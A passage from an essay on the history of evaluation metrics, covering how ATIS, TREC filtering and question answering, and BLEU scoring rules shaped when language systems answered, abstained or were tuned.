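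The weight on wrong answers determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If a wrong answer has weight w and No Answer has weight 1, the error penalty L is w − 1, and the confidence threshold L/(1 + L) becomes 1 − 1/w. With w = 2, a system should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With w = 1, the threshold is 0, as under plain accuracy.

A system that never answers has a weighted error of 100%, and a system that answers almost half its queries correctly can do worse. In November 1992 the speech recogniser from INRS, a Canadian research institute, was incomplete and returned nothing, so the group's system gave No Answer to all 674 scored queries and had a weighted error of 100%. On typed input, the institute's system answered 317 queries correctly and 327 wrongly, for a weighted error of 101.5%.

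The organisers soon had some evidence about the right weight. Hirschman and Pao (1993), in *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, studied how quickly users noticed a misunderstanding and how much it hindered them in solving a problem. Across several experiments, users detected more than 85% of misunderstandings. For one system, Hirschman and colleagues report that users noticed the error before their next query in 90% of cases and took several turns to recover in the other 10%. The resulting estimate for w was 1.25, which follows if a noticed error counts the same as No Answer and an unnoticed one counts about 3.5 times as much.

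A weight of 1.25 puts the threshold at 0.2, so a system should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds one in five, even if it is probably wrong. That seems reasonable when users can easily recognise a wrong answer, as when someone asks about Boston and sees flights from Baltimore, but it would be poor advice where they can't.

A later measurement supports the original weight. *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) examined a Carnegie Mellon travel-planning system that estimated whether it had understood each utterance. Accepting a misunderstood utterance did about as much harm as rejecting one that the system had understood. Equal harm corresponds to w = 2, which places a wrong answer one point below No Answer and No Answer one point below a right answer. The two estimates come from different systems and measure harm differently, so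 neither settles what the ATIS weight should have been.

### How SRI decided when to answer

SRI built abstention into its entry for February 1992. The system looked for words and phrases that fitted one of 20 templates, such as one for flights with slots for the origin and the number of stops. It then scored the best template, mainly by the proportion of the query's words that it could account for. If the score fell below a threshold, the system gave no answer.

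Appelt and Jackson set the threshold at about 0.85 for the evaluation but typically at 0.5 when collecting data from live users. They thought users would stay more interested if they got even an imperfect answer than if the system kept replying that it didn't understand.

For the evaluation, they also made the system refuse every query after one it had failed to answer, until the user clearly started a new topic. Otherwise it might have misinterpreted follow-up phrases such as "those flights". Appelt and Jackson call this a "ridiculous" way to treat a real user, but preliminary tests had suggested that it would give the best score.

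After the official test, they reran the system with other settings. The table gives four of the results for the 687 typed queries, and its last column counts both kinds of failure equally.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | No Answer | Weighted error (w = 2) | Error with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% | 30.1% |
| Official entry | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% | 22.4% |
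| Always answer | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8% | 19.4% |
| Maximum recall | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0% | 17.8% |

"Always answer" kept the official threshold but let the system attempt follow-up questions after a failure. It produced 33 more answers than the official entry, with 21 more right and 12 more wrong. About 64% of the extra answers were right, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so SRI had been too cautious even for the score it was trying to improve.

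"Maximum recall" also accepted very low template scores. It produced another 37 answers, of which only 11 were right on balance, or 30%. These guesses made the weighted error worse, but with w = 1 or w = 1.25 they would have made "maximum recall" the best of the four settings. The best setting for this system therefore depended on a weight that the organisers had picked by intuition.

With speech input, the choice of setting mattered less. The system answered 68 more queries under "maximum recall" than under "maximum precision", but the weighted error changed by less than one point. About 54% of the extra answers were right, so the gains and losses almost cancelled. Appelt and Jackson welcomed this because they wanted the score to reflect how much a system could understand rather than how readily it answered. But a score that barely changes with the answering policy also gives developers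 little reason to improve that policy.

### The reversal of 1993

In 1993 DARPA, which had just been renamed ARPA, changed the rule. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that the agency's programme manager had the double weight reconsidered. For the tests at the end of that year, NIST reported only an unweighted error, which counted a wrong answer and No Answer the same. The paper does not give the reason for the change, but it says that most developers appeared to change their strategies in response and that "little use was made" of No Answer.

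This can be checked group by group in the official tables. The 1992 figures come from the February report and, for November, from *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues. All are percentages of the scored queries, for typed input. Where a group entered several systems, the table shows the one with the lowest error.

| Group | No Answer, Feb. 1992 | No Answer, Nov. 1992 | No Answer, Dec. 1993 | Wrong, Nov. 1992 | Wrong, Dec. 1993 |
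|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| MIT | 7.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| SRI | 13.7 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| AT&T | 14.6 | 4.7 | 0 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| CRIM (Canada) | – | 2.8 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 19.8 |
| Paramax, later Unisys | 37.0 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 20.8 |

Some of these rows are weak evidence of the rule's effect. AT&T used Carnegie Mellon's language system in 1993, so its two figures are for different programs. Carnegie Mellon's own system had hardly ever abstained, even when abstaining counted less against a system than a wrong answer. SRI's 1993 figure is for a corrected version that it submitted late. In its original entry, a programming fault had replaced some answers with "No Answer", which brought the rate to 8.0%.

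BBN, MIT and SRI provide the best evidence, although their use of No Answer was already falling under the old rule. BBN's rate fell from 12.7% to 8.0% during 1992, and it might have kept falling anyway as the system improved. The combined rate of wrong answers and No Answers makes that explanation less likely. BBN's combined rate fell from 23.3% of queries to 15.0% during 1992 as the system improved. In 1993 it was almost unchanged at 14.7%, but nearly all of the failures were now wrong answers. At MIT the combined rate rose slightly, from 11.0% to 12.5%, while No Answer disappeared. The speech tests show the same change, with MIT's No Answers going from 8.6% of queries to none.

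The test data also changed. The organisers had expanded the database from 11 cities to 46, and the share of test queries that depended on earlier ones rose from 25% to 34%. NIST thought these context-dependent queries had become harder too. Harder queries should make a system less certain and more likely to abstain, so they are a poor explanation for the disappearance of No Answer. But they could explain some of the increase in wrong answers, and the tables don't show how many of those answers replaced a No Answer.

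The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that several well-funded groups that had used abstention more or less gave it up within one round of testing, as the arithmetic predicts for w = 1. The organisers also observed this. No control group continued under the old rule. The tables also do not show whether the developers stopped working on error detection or only switched off a threshold, which would have been much easier to reverse.

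Unisys is an exception, since it still gave No Answer to 22.3% of the typed queries when even a wild guess would not have lowered its score. Pallett and colleagues observe that the groups taking part without ARPA funding typically kept using the option more than others did, but they do not say why. These groups may have had less time to adapt, or their programs may often have failed to produce any answer. A change in scoring would not have fixed such failures, because it can affect only how often a system withholds an answer it has.

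### Clarifying questions and the trial with live users

Neither version of the rule made allowance for a system that handled uncertainty by asking a question. Suppose a user requests "evening flights to Denver" and the system asks whether the user wants to leave or arrive in the evening, as a travel agent might well do. In the ATIS tests only data from the database could be correct, so the scoring program counted any question from the system as a wrong answer. Until 1993 a question was therefore penalized twice as heavily as No Answer. Afterwards the two were scored the same, but a guess had some chance of being right.

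Hirschman and colleagues, who helped run the evaluations, admitted that their method "actively discourages experimentation with mixed initiative", meaning dialogue in which either side can ask questions. It did so because it used recorded queries, and a recorded user can't answer a new question. If the system had asked a question in the original conversation, annotators excluded the user's reply from scoring when it couldn't be understood without that question.

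Several groups had begun to maintain one system for demonstrations and another for the benchmark, partly because a useful program and a high-scoring one had to do different things. Benchmark scores also did not reflect response time, which matters a great deal in conversation.

In October 1992 the organisers tried a different kind of test. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and SRI took part with spoken input, and Paramax with typed input. Each group recruited eight people, who used its system to solve four travel-planning problems with known solutions. The organisers recorded whether people solved the problems and how long they took, and asked them how satisfied they were.

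Human judges then reviewed the log of every conversation. They could mark an answer as partially correct, which the automatic comparison did not allow. They could also mark a question from the system as appropriate or inappropriate, so a sensible clarifying question no longer counted as an error. Any two judges agreed about 90% of the time, and a judge needed only 5 to 15 minutes for each problem. Developers found the logs unexpectedly useful for finding faults in how their systems handled dialogue.

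The trial was less successful at ranking systems. Each system had only eight users, and the users differed from one laboratory to the next, so a better result might have reflected more capable users. Some problems went unsolved on every system. Some users left out information that the instructions asked for, which made it hard to tell whether they had solved the problem. Hirschman and colleagues concluded that a valid comparison would need either more users, with the same training at every laboratory, or a single site where people could try all the systems. Either option would have cost much more than sending out recordings.

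NIST treated the trial as a dry run and left it out of the official results. The organisers planned to continue the experiments, but the official 1993 tests again used recorded queries and database answers.

DARPA returned to live users in its later Communicator programme, which measured whether people completed tasks such as planning a trip and how satisfied they were. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) found that speech recognition errors reduced task completion about half as much in 2001 as in 2000. They credit developers with finding better strategies for completing a task despite misrecognised words. Comparing two years can't establish that the new measure caused this improvement, but developers now had a reason to work on recovering from errors, which they had lacked under the ATIS score.

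## Document filtering and question answering at TREC, 1995 to 2003

At the end of 1993, the ATIS tests run by NIST stopped scoring a wrong answer lower than no answer. Two years later, NIST began a text filtering evaluation in which a system could again score lower than one that returned nothing.

The document filtering and question answering evaluations were part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared evaluations that NIST started in 1992 for systems that search text. NIST gives every group the same large collection of documents, often news stories, and the same *topics*, which are written descriptions of what a user wants to find. Its assessors then judge which of the returned documents are relevant. Since 1995 the conference has also had separate tracks for particular problems. By 1998 it attracted 56 groups from 13 countries.

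### Why filtering depends on the score

In an ordinary search, the system ranks documents and the user decides how far down the list to read, so the system only has to get the order right. In the filtering track, documents arrived one at a time, like stories on a newswire, and the system had to decide immediately whether to send each one to a user with a standing interest in the topic. So it needed a cut-off as well as a good order, and the best cut-off depends on how much the user minds irrelevant documents. Robertson and Soboroff (2002), in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, observe that good ranking methods tend to do well whatever evaluation measure is used, while a good method for accepting and rejecting documents has to be closely tied to the measure.

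The measure they used in 2002 was a *linear utility*:

utility = 2 × relevant documents returned − irrelevant documents returned.

If a document has probability p of being relevant, returning it changes the expected score by 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so a system should return it when p is above one third. A system that returns 40 documents on a topic, 18 of them relevant, scores 36 − 22 = 14. If it lowers its cut-off and returns 30 more, of which 6 are relevant, it gains 12 points, loses 24 and ends up with 2. A weaker system that returns 40 documents, only 10 of them relevant, scores −10, less than the 0 it would get for returning nothing.

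Earlier versions used other weights. In 1997, one measure also took points off for relevant documents that a system missed. In *The Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)*, edited by Voorhees and Harman (1999), David Hull of the Xerox Research Centre Europe explains that this measure changed because the number of missed documents was hard to estimate and most systems had ended up with negative scores. The 1998 track used two measures called F1 and F3, which are unrelated to the F-measure.

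| Measure | Relevant document | Irrelevant document | Return if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (1998) | +3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| F3 (1998) | +4 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Utility in 2000 and 2002 | +2 | −1 | 0.33 |

### Scores below zero in 1998

NIST's *TREC-7 Batch Filtering Results, F1 Measure* lists the scores of six systems on 50 topics. In batch filtering, the easier form of the test, systems could train on a year of news stories with assessors' judgments before filtering the next two years. Even so, 97 of the 300 scores are negative. Another 66 are zero, in most cases probably because the system returned nothing. Under the more lenient F3, 77 of the 300 scores in *TREC-7 Batch Filtering Results, F3 Measure* are negative.

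The systems differed widely. Under F1, the one from Queens College in New York scored below zero on 5 topics and the one from the University of Toulouse on 27. The systems did worst on topics with few relevant documents. Fourteen topics had 13 or fewer, and on these the six systems had 4 positive scores out of 84, against 37 negative ones. On one of the four topics with a single known relevant document, every system lost points, from 21 for the most cautious to 1,073 for Toulouse.

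In *adaptive filtering*, the harder form, a system started with only the topic description and learned whether a document was relevant only after returning it. Hull compared eleven such runs (a run is one set of results that a group submits) with an imaginary system that returned nothing. Under F1, all eleven ranked below the imaginary system on average, and Hull suggested that the measure was an "unrealistically tough standard" for this task. Groups submitted eleven separate runs for F3, and six of those ranked above the imaginary system. Whether adaptive filtering looked worse than returning nothing therefore depended heavily on weights that the organisers had chosen for the experiment without asking any users how annoying they found irrelevant documents.

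Penalties also made scores more sensitive to missing judgments. Assessors could not read every document, and TREC usually treated the unjudged ones as irrelevant. Under F1, a relevant document that nobody had judged therefore lost a system 2 points instead of earning it 3. On one topic, a run from the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce scored −844 this way. Using a random sample of the documents the run had returned, Hull estimated its score at 2,197, plus or minus 930.

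### A floor, normalisation and a second measure

Linear utility was also hard to average across topics, because a system could earn far more points on a topic with many relevant documents. AT&T's batch system earned 1,801 points under F1 over all 50 topics, and 786 of them came from one topic with 843 relevant documents. A very bad result on one topic could also cancel out good results on many others.

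Hull tried two remedies in 1998. He ranked the systems within each topic and averaged the ranks, which gave every topic equal weight but ignored the size of the differences between systems. He also tried a floor on negative scores, reasoning that a user who keeps receiving irrelevant documents will eventually delete the request. He considered the choice of floor fairly arbitrary, so he plotted the results for floors equivalent to 25 to 800 irrelevant documents. By 2000 the official utility had a lower bound, according to NIST's *Filtering Track*, a summary of that year's test.

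In 2002 the organisers first divided a system's utility on each topic by the highest possible utility, which was 2 points for every relevant document. They raised any result below −0.5 to −0.5, and then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1:

scaled utility = (max(utility / maximum, −0.5) + 0.5) / 1.5.

A system that returned nothing scored 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. For a topic with 40 relevant documents, the maximum utility is 80. A system that returns 50 documents, 30 of them relevant, has a utility of 40, half the maximum, and a scaled score of 0.67. A system that returns only irrelevant documents scores 0 whether it returns 40 or 4,000.

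The floor kept one very low score from dominating the average, but it also meant that a system already at the floor lost nothing by making more errors. On the smallest topic of 2002, which had nine relevant documents, a system that returned nothing relevant reached the floor after nine irrelevant documents.

The organisers also added a second measure, and groups could choose which one to optimise. In 2000 it was the number of relevant documents returned divided by the total returned, or by a fixed minimum if the total was smaller, so that a system could not get a perfect score by returning one safe document. From 2001 it was a version of the F-measure that favours precision:

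F = 1.25 × R / (N + 0.25 × K),

where R is the number of relevant documents returned, N the number of all documents returned and K the number of relevant documents that exist.

As in the Message Understanding Conferences, returning nothing scores 0 under this measure, and the incentive to guess is strongest for weak systems. Adding a document raises the score on average if its probability of relevance is above 0.8 × F. This cut-off is 0.32 for a system with an F of 0.4, almost the same as under the 2002 utility, but only 0.08 for a system with an F of 0.1.

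In 2002, Robertson and Soboroff could finally report that most adaptive systems outperformed one that returned nothing, which they called "a welcome result". The adaptive systems also did about as well as batch systems that had started with much more information. Better methods probably explain some of the improvement, but the test had also become easier. Systems now started with three examples of relevant documents, and the threshold was one third instead of 0.4, the level at which every adaptive run had failed in 1998.

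The improvement was also uneven. Assessors wrote half of the 100 topics in 2002, and the organisers made the other half with little effort by combining pairs of news categories. Systems did so much worse on the combined categories that the organisers doubted these topics were useful. Filtering was no longer among the six tracks at the next year's conference, according to NIST's *Proceedings 2003* (2003).

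### Research on setting thresholds

The penalty led researchers to work on estimating how likely a document was to be relevant. In 1998 the most successful adaptive systems concentrated on the cut-off and did little to refine their search terms. One run, from a team at City University in London, the University of Sheffield and Microsoft, never changed its search terms and was still highly competitive.

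The company CLARITECH entered several runs, one of which stopped returning documents for the final year on any topic where its cumulative score was negative after two years. That run did much better than a matching one that kept returning them, and it was the only run to come close to the always-silent system under F1. Stopping early improves the score without improving the system's judgment of documents, but it might also suit a user who has received two years of mostly irrelevant stories.

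Several groups did not adjust their thresholds to the utility measures and scored poorly, although Hull notes that their systems were often quite competitive on precision and recall. He thought such systems were unlikely to perform badly in practice. A poor utility score could therefore mean that a system was bad at finding relevant documents, or only that its developers had not set the threshold for this test.

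Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, describes how Microsoft's system estimated probabilities. A search engine gives each document a match score, which is good for ordering documents but is usually far from a probability. The system therefore converted match scores with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + γ × s / s₁,

where s is the document's match score and s₁ is the average score of the top 1% of retrieved documents. The constants β and γ came from earlier TREC data. Suppose that β is −5 and γ is 3. A document that scores 1.2 times the reference average then has a probability of relevance of about 20%, and the system should reject it under the 2002 utility. A document that scores 1.5 times the average has a probability of about 38%, which is high enough.

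As judgments came in, the system corrected β but kept γ, the slope of the line, fixed. It received judgments only on documents it returned, which all had high match scores, and γ is hard to estimate from such a narrow range of scores. To keep β from changing too much after the first few judgments, the method also added some imaginary documents that supported the original estimate.

A system that learns only from the documents it returns also has difficulty correcting a threshold that is too high. The user receives nothing, and Robertson points out that it is hard to tell whether the system is too strict or nothing relevant has appeared. A threshold that is too low is easier to notice, because the user receives many irrelevant documents. Some groups therefore began with a low threshold and accepted early losses from returning documents that were probably irrelevant, so that the system could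 learn from the relevance judgments on them.

Robertson credits the track with helping to stimulate other research on thresholds, and cites two papers from 2001. Nobody can say how much of this work would have happened anyway, because there was no comparison field without a penalty. But the methods were designed around the track's measures and tested on them, which is more convincing evidence of the track's influence than a rise in publications alone. The penalty also stayed in place for several years, unlike the one in ATIS, so groups had time to build on each other's methods.

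### Ranking answers by confidence

TREC's question answering track started in 1999. Systems received factual questions such as "Who invented the paper clip?" and had to find the answers in a large collection of news articles. For the first three years, a system could offer five answers to each question in order of preference, and it scored 1 divided by the rank of its first correct answer. A correct answer in third place earned a third of a point, and the system lost nothing for wrong answers ranked below it.

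In 2002 each system had to give exactly one response to each of 500 questions and list the questions from the one it was most confident about to the one it was least confident about. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, explains that systems must be able to recognise when they do not know an answer, since in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know". With Q questions, the new *confidence-weighted score* was

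score = (1/Q) × the sum, for i from 1 to Q, of (number right among the first i) / i.

Suppose there are four questions and a system answers two of them correctly. Its score depends on where it puts them.

| Order of the answers | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 1/1 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.79 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, right | 0/1 | 0/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 0.21 |

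Plain accuracy is 50% in both cases. The score rewards a system for ranking its likely answers above its unlikely ones, but it does not test calibration, because the system never states how confident it is. A system that assigned every answer a probability of at least 99% would score the same as one that assigned lower probabilities but gave the same answers in the same order. The score does not encourage abstention either, because every question needed a response and a system could put its least likely answers at the bottom of the list, where a correct guess raised the score and a wrong one did not lower it.

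The new score changed the order of the leading systems. The run exactanswer finished ahead of pris2002, although it had 19 fewer correct answers (54.2% against 58.0%). BBN, which had also competed in ATIS, benefited too. Xu, Licuanan and colleagues report in *TREC2002 QA at BBN* that their best run answered only 28.4% of questions correctly but scored 0.499. Ranking its answers at random would have scored about 0.284, and ranking them perfectly 0.641, so its confidence estimates achieved about 60% of the possible gain.

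BBN's basic system estimated the chance that an answer was right from three simple features: the type of question, the number of words the question shared with the text around the answer, and whether the answer fitted the verb. For a question about who killed someone, for example, the answer should be the subject of "killed". On questions from earlier years, answers that passed the verb test were right 49% of the time, and the others 23%. The system looked up how often answers with each feature had been right in the past and averaged the three figures. This achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

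The best run also searched the web. It estimated confidence from how often an answer appeared in Google's result summaries and whether the basic system had found the same answer in the news collection. Another BBN run used the web in much the same way but estimated confidence from the answer's frequency and the question type. This second run got two more questions right but scored only 0.468. Under plain accuracy, the group would have had no reason to prefer the first run.

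### The measure's stability and its end

This score depends so heavily on the order of the answers that a single disputed judgment can change it noticeably. A correct answer raises the share of correct answers at its own rank and at every rank below it. With 500 questions, a correct answer adds about 0.014 to the score if it is ranked first and 0.000004 if it is ranked last, whereas under plain accuracy each correct answer adds 0.002.

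Voorhees tested whether this made the results unreliable. Three assessors judged every answer. Leaving aside the answers that all three considered wrong, they disagreed on half of the rest. Many of these disputes were about whether an answer was exact, such as whether "Kidman" would do for "Nicole Kidman". She then ranked the systems using each set of judgments and compared these rankings with the official one, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 is the value expected from random orders. The average agreement was 0.930 for the new confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the number of right answers. The new score was slightly less stable, but she considered anything above 0.9 acceptable.

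She also compared pairs of systems on separate sets of questions to see how often the sets favoured different systems. From this she estimated that two scores had to differ by at least 0.07 before the chance of picking the wrong system fell below 5%. By that standard, the systems in third to fifth place were equally good, as were those in sixth to tenth. The 0.03 gap between the two BBN runs is also too small to show that one method of estimating confidence was better.

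NIST used the measure for only one year. In 2003 the main task combined factual questions with requests for lists and definitions, and NIST's *Proceedings* (2003) describes a final score made up of separate scores for the three types. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes the same component scores, with plain accuracy as the main score for factual questions. Neither account gives a reason for dropping the confidence ranking. Instability is unlikely to be the reason, since Voorhees had found the measure acceptable. The new format may have been, though this is a guess, because lists and definitions earn partial credit and do not fit easily into one ranking of right and wrong answers. After the change, a system no longer gained anything by identifying its doubtful answers.

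### Questions without an answer

The track also included questions that the collection could not answer, and a system could respond to any question with "NIL". This meant "the collection contains no answer", not "I don't know", and the assessors marked it right or wrong like any other response. In 2002 it was right for 46 of the 500 questions, so a system that always responded "NIL" would have had an accuracy of 9.2%.

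Many systems nevertheless used "NIL" when they had failed to find an answer, and put those responses at the end of their rankings. This was sensible under the rules, since "NIL" had some chance of being right and systems had no way to say they didn't know. But it meant that they often claimed falsely that the collection contained no answer. Voorhees found that, apart from the top-scoring run, systems had trouble recognising when there was no answer. The c@1 measure later gave systems credit for leaving a question unanswered.

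NIST kept the "NIL" response after it dropped the confidence ranking. NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* lists 30 questions for which "NIL" was correct that year. In 2004 it was correct for 22 of 230 factual questions. The rates that Voorhees reports imply that the best system, from Language Computer Corporation, responded "NIL" 14 times and was right 12 times, while the runner-up, from the University of Wales at Bangor, did so 77 times and was right 19 times. IBM's system never used the response and still tied for fifth place on factual questions. NIST published these rates for every system, but the main score treated "NIL" like any other answer, whether it was right or wrong.

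## Machine translation and the BLEU score, 2002 to today

Machine translation researchers kept BLEU as their main metric for about two decades, whereas the organisers of ATIS and TREC changed their scoring rules within a few years of introducing them. BLEU measures how closely a system's output matches human translations of the same text. In 2006 researchers published good evidence that BLEU could rank systems badly, yet by 2020 the field relied on it more exclusively than it had in 2010.

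### How BLEU works

IBM researchers introduced BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002). It was the kind of practical evaluation method that ALPAC had wanted.

The calculation uses *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program computes the precision pₙ, the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in a human reference translation. It clips the counts, so if "the" occurs twice in the reference, the output gets credit for at most two uses of it. Without clipping, an output that only repeated "the" would have perfect single-word precision.

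The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which means that it multiplies them and takes the fourth root. A poor result at any length therefore pulls down the whole score. Precision alone would reward a system for translating only the few words it was sure of, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. With c words in the output and r in the reference,

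BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "the minister will not attend the meeting in Paris next week", which has 11 words, and a system produces "the minister will not attend the talks in the city", which has 10. After clipping, 7 of the 10 single words match, along with 5 of the 9 pairs, 4 of the 8 triples and 3 of the 7 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.54 and the brevity penalty is e^(−0.1), or 0.90, so BLEU is 0.486. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, so they would report 48.6. The table compares this output with two other translations of the same sentence.

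| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister will not attend the talks in the city | 7/10 | 5/9 | 4/8 | 3/7 | 0.90 | 48.6 |
| the minister will attend the meeting in Paris next week | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 0.90 | 71.1 |
| next week the minister will be absent from the meeting in Paris | 9/12 | 6/11 | 3/10 | 1/9 | 1 | 34.2 |

The second output scores highest because it leaves out only one word, even though it reverses the meaning. The third is accurate but scores lowest because its wording differs from the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such scoring errors partly cancel out, and they can use several references to cover more wordings. But the formula gives "not" the same weight as "the", and it gives a system no credit for marking a phrase as doubtful.

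### Tuning systems against the score

In a conference paper the same year, Papineni (2002) called BLEU "cheap, fast, and good". Human evaluation was expensive and slow. Judges in a 2006 evaluation took about two minutes to rate five translations of one sentence (Koehn and Monz, *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, 2006). At that rate, one person would need about 13 hours to rate a single system on 2,000 sentences. A program can calculate BLEU almost instantly once the reference translations exist.

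This speed let developers automate part of their work. The leading systems of the time were phrase-based statistical systems, which learned to translate short word sequences from large collections of translated text. To choose between possible translations, such a system computed a weighted sum of several scores, such as how often a phrase had been translated a certain way and how fluent the result looked. In 2003 Franz Josef Och introduced *minimum error rate training*, in which a program searches for the weights that give the best evaluation score on a set of practice sentences. The search requires a new evaluation for every setting it tries, which would be impractical with human judges.

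Researchers therefore optimized their systems for BLEU during development and then used it to test them afterwards. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that papers routinely presented higher BLEU scores as evidence of improvement without showing any translations.

### Where human judges disagreed with BLEU

Callison-Burch and his co-authors first showed how little BLEU constrains word order. Wherever a pair of neighbouring words in the output does not match the references, one can cut the sentence there and rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. An output of k words with b matching pairs has (k − b)! such arrangements. An 18-word sentence with 10 matching pairs therefore has 8!, or 40,320, most of them nonsense. In one competition entry, some sentences had more than 10⁷³.

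In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU score. That entry was partly human work, since English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were phrase-based statistical systems, most of them tuned on BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU with the judges' scores for *adequacy*, meaning how much of the reference's meaning a translation conveys. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy among the six automatic systems, but 14% when the human-assisted entry was included. One test sentence was about an Iranian official boycotting a conference. The system BLEU ranked second failed to convey that he would stay away, and the judges gave its translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The human-assisted translation did convey this and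 received 5 and 4, although the two had similar numbers of matching n-grams.

Because a human-assisted entry is unusual, the researchers also tested Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems on 300 French sentences. They had trained one of the statistical systems on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

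The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly shared evaluation that started in 2005, ran a larger comparison in 2006. Its organisers, Koehn and Monz, tested how well systems translated European Parliament speeches and newspaper editorials. The statistical systems had trained on parliamentary speeches. The table gives Systran's ranks for adequacy and BLEU. A range means that the organisers could not reliably separate Systran from the systems ranked near it.

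| Direction | Systems | Speeches: judges | Speeches: BLEU | Editorials: judges | Editorials: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1–8 | 9 |
| German to English | 10 | 3–9 | 10 | 1–4 | 7–9 |
| English to French | 7 | 2–7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German | 7 | 5–6 | 7 | 1 | 1–6 |

On the speeches, BLEU ranked Systran last in all four translation directions. In three of them, Systran scored below a University of Valencia system that the judges considered much worse. For German editorials, Systran had the highest average adequacy score, but BLEU ranked it between seventh and ninth.

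These ranks are uncertain, and their ranges wide, because each system received only 300 to 400 judgments of each kind. Systran's developers had also not adapted it to parliamentary language. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU rewarded the exact jargon of the reference where people would accept a synonym. That would explain why the gap was smaller on the editorials, but not why some of it remained.

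Several groups had tried to add grammatical analysis or to identify which sense of a word the writer intended, but had failed to raise their BLEU scores. Callison-Burch and his colleagues suggested re-evaluating some of this work with human judges. Nobody knows how much of it would have succeeded, but while researchers used BLEU to judge improvement, a method that produced better translations with less familiar wording could look like a failure.

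They still considered BLEU appropriate for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems built in similar ways, and tuning weights until someone found a better metric. The 87% figure supports their view because it comes from six systems of the same type. Most research groups were comparing a phrase-based system with a slightly different one, so BLEU often suited their immediate purpose, but it was a poor guide to whether the whole approach was right.

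### BLEU's survival to 2020

Researchers soon had plenty of alternatives to BLEU. WMT collected new human judgments every year, and its metrics task used them to test proposed replacements. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, reports that 10 to 15 groups entered the workshop each year and that newcomers received a working baseline system, which made it easy to take part.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined how translation quality was evaluated in 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020, this share was 82.1%. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU. Apart from the papers that proposed them, 89% of these metrics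 never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences.

Marie and colleagues think researchers stayed with BLEU because it kept their results comparable with earlier work and because a difference of one BLEU point felt more meaningful than a difference on an unfamiliar scale. Some reviewers also demanded it. One wrote in 2017 of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a rival metric. An individual author therefore had little to gain by switching, even if the field would have been better off had everyone switched.

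Comparability was a weaker argument for BLEU than it seemed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers compared their results with scores copied from other papers. But a BLEU score depends on how a program splits text into words and handles capitals and punctuation. Marie and his co-authors took a Chinese-to-English entry from the 2020 WMT evaluation and raised its score from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only this processing. Many papers would have presented a much smaller difference as progress. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, solves the problem by standardising the calculation, but many authors still did not use it in 2020.

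When the researchers replaced one sentence of a Japanese-to-English entry with an empty line, BLEU stayed at 25.5, but when they replaced it with one word repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell to 18.7. A system that occasionally declined to translate a sentence would thus have lost almost nothing and gained nothing, while one that declined every sentence would have scored zero.

The association that publishes much of this research gave the original BLEU paper a Test-of-Time award in 2018.

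### Learned metrics and the use of BLEU today

The metrics that eventually displaced BLEU at WMT are neural networks. One of the best known is COMET, from the translation company Unbabel. Its developers take a language model and train it further to predict human ratings of translations. Unbabel points out that COMET also takes the original sentence as input, which helps it detect errors that a comparison with the reference translation would miss. It can also score "will be absent from" as much the same in meaning as "will not attend", which n-gram matching cannot do.

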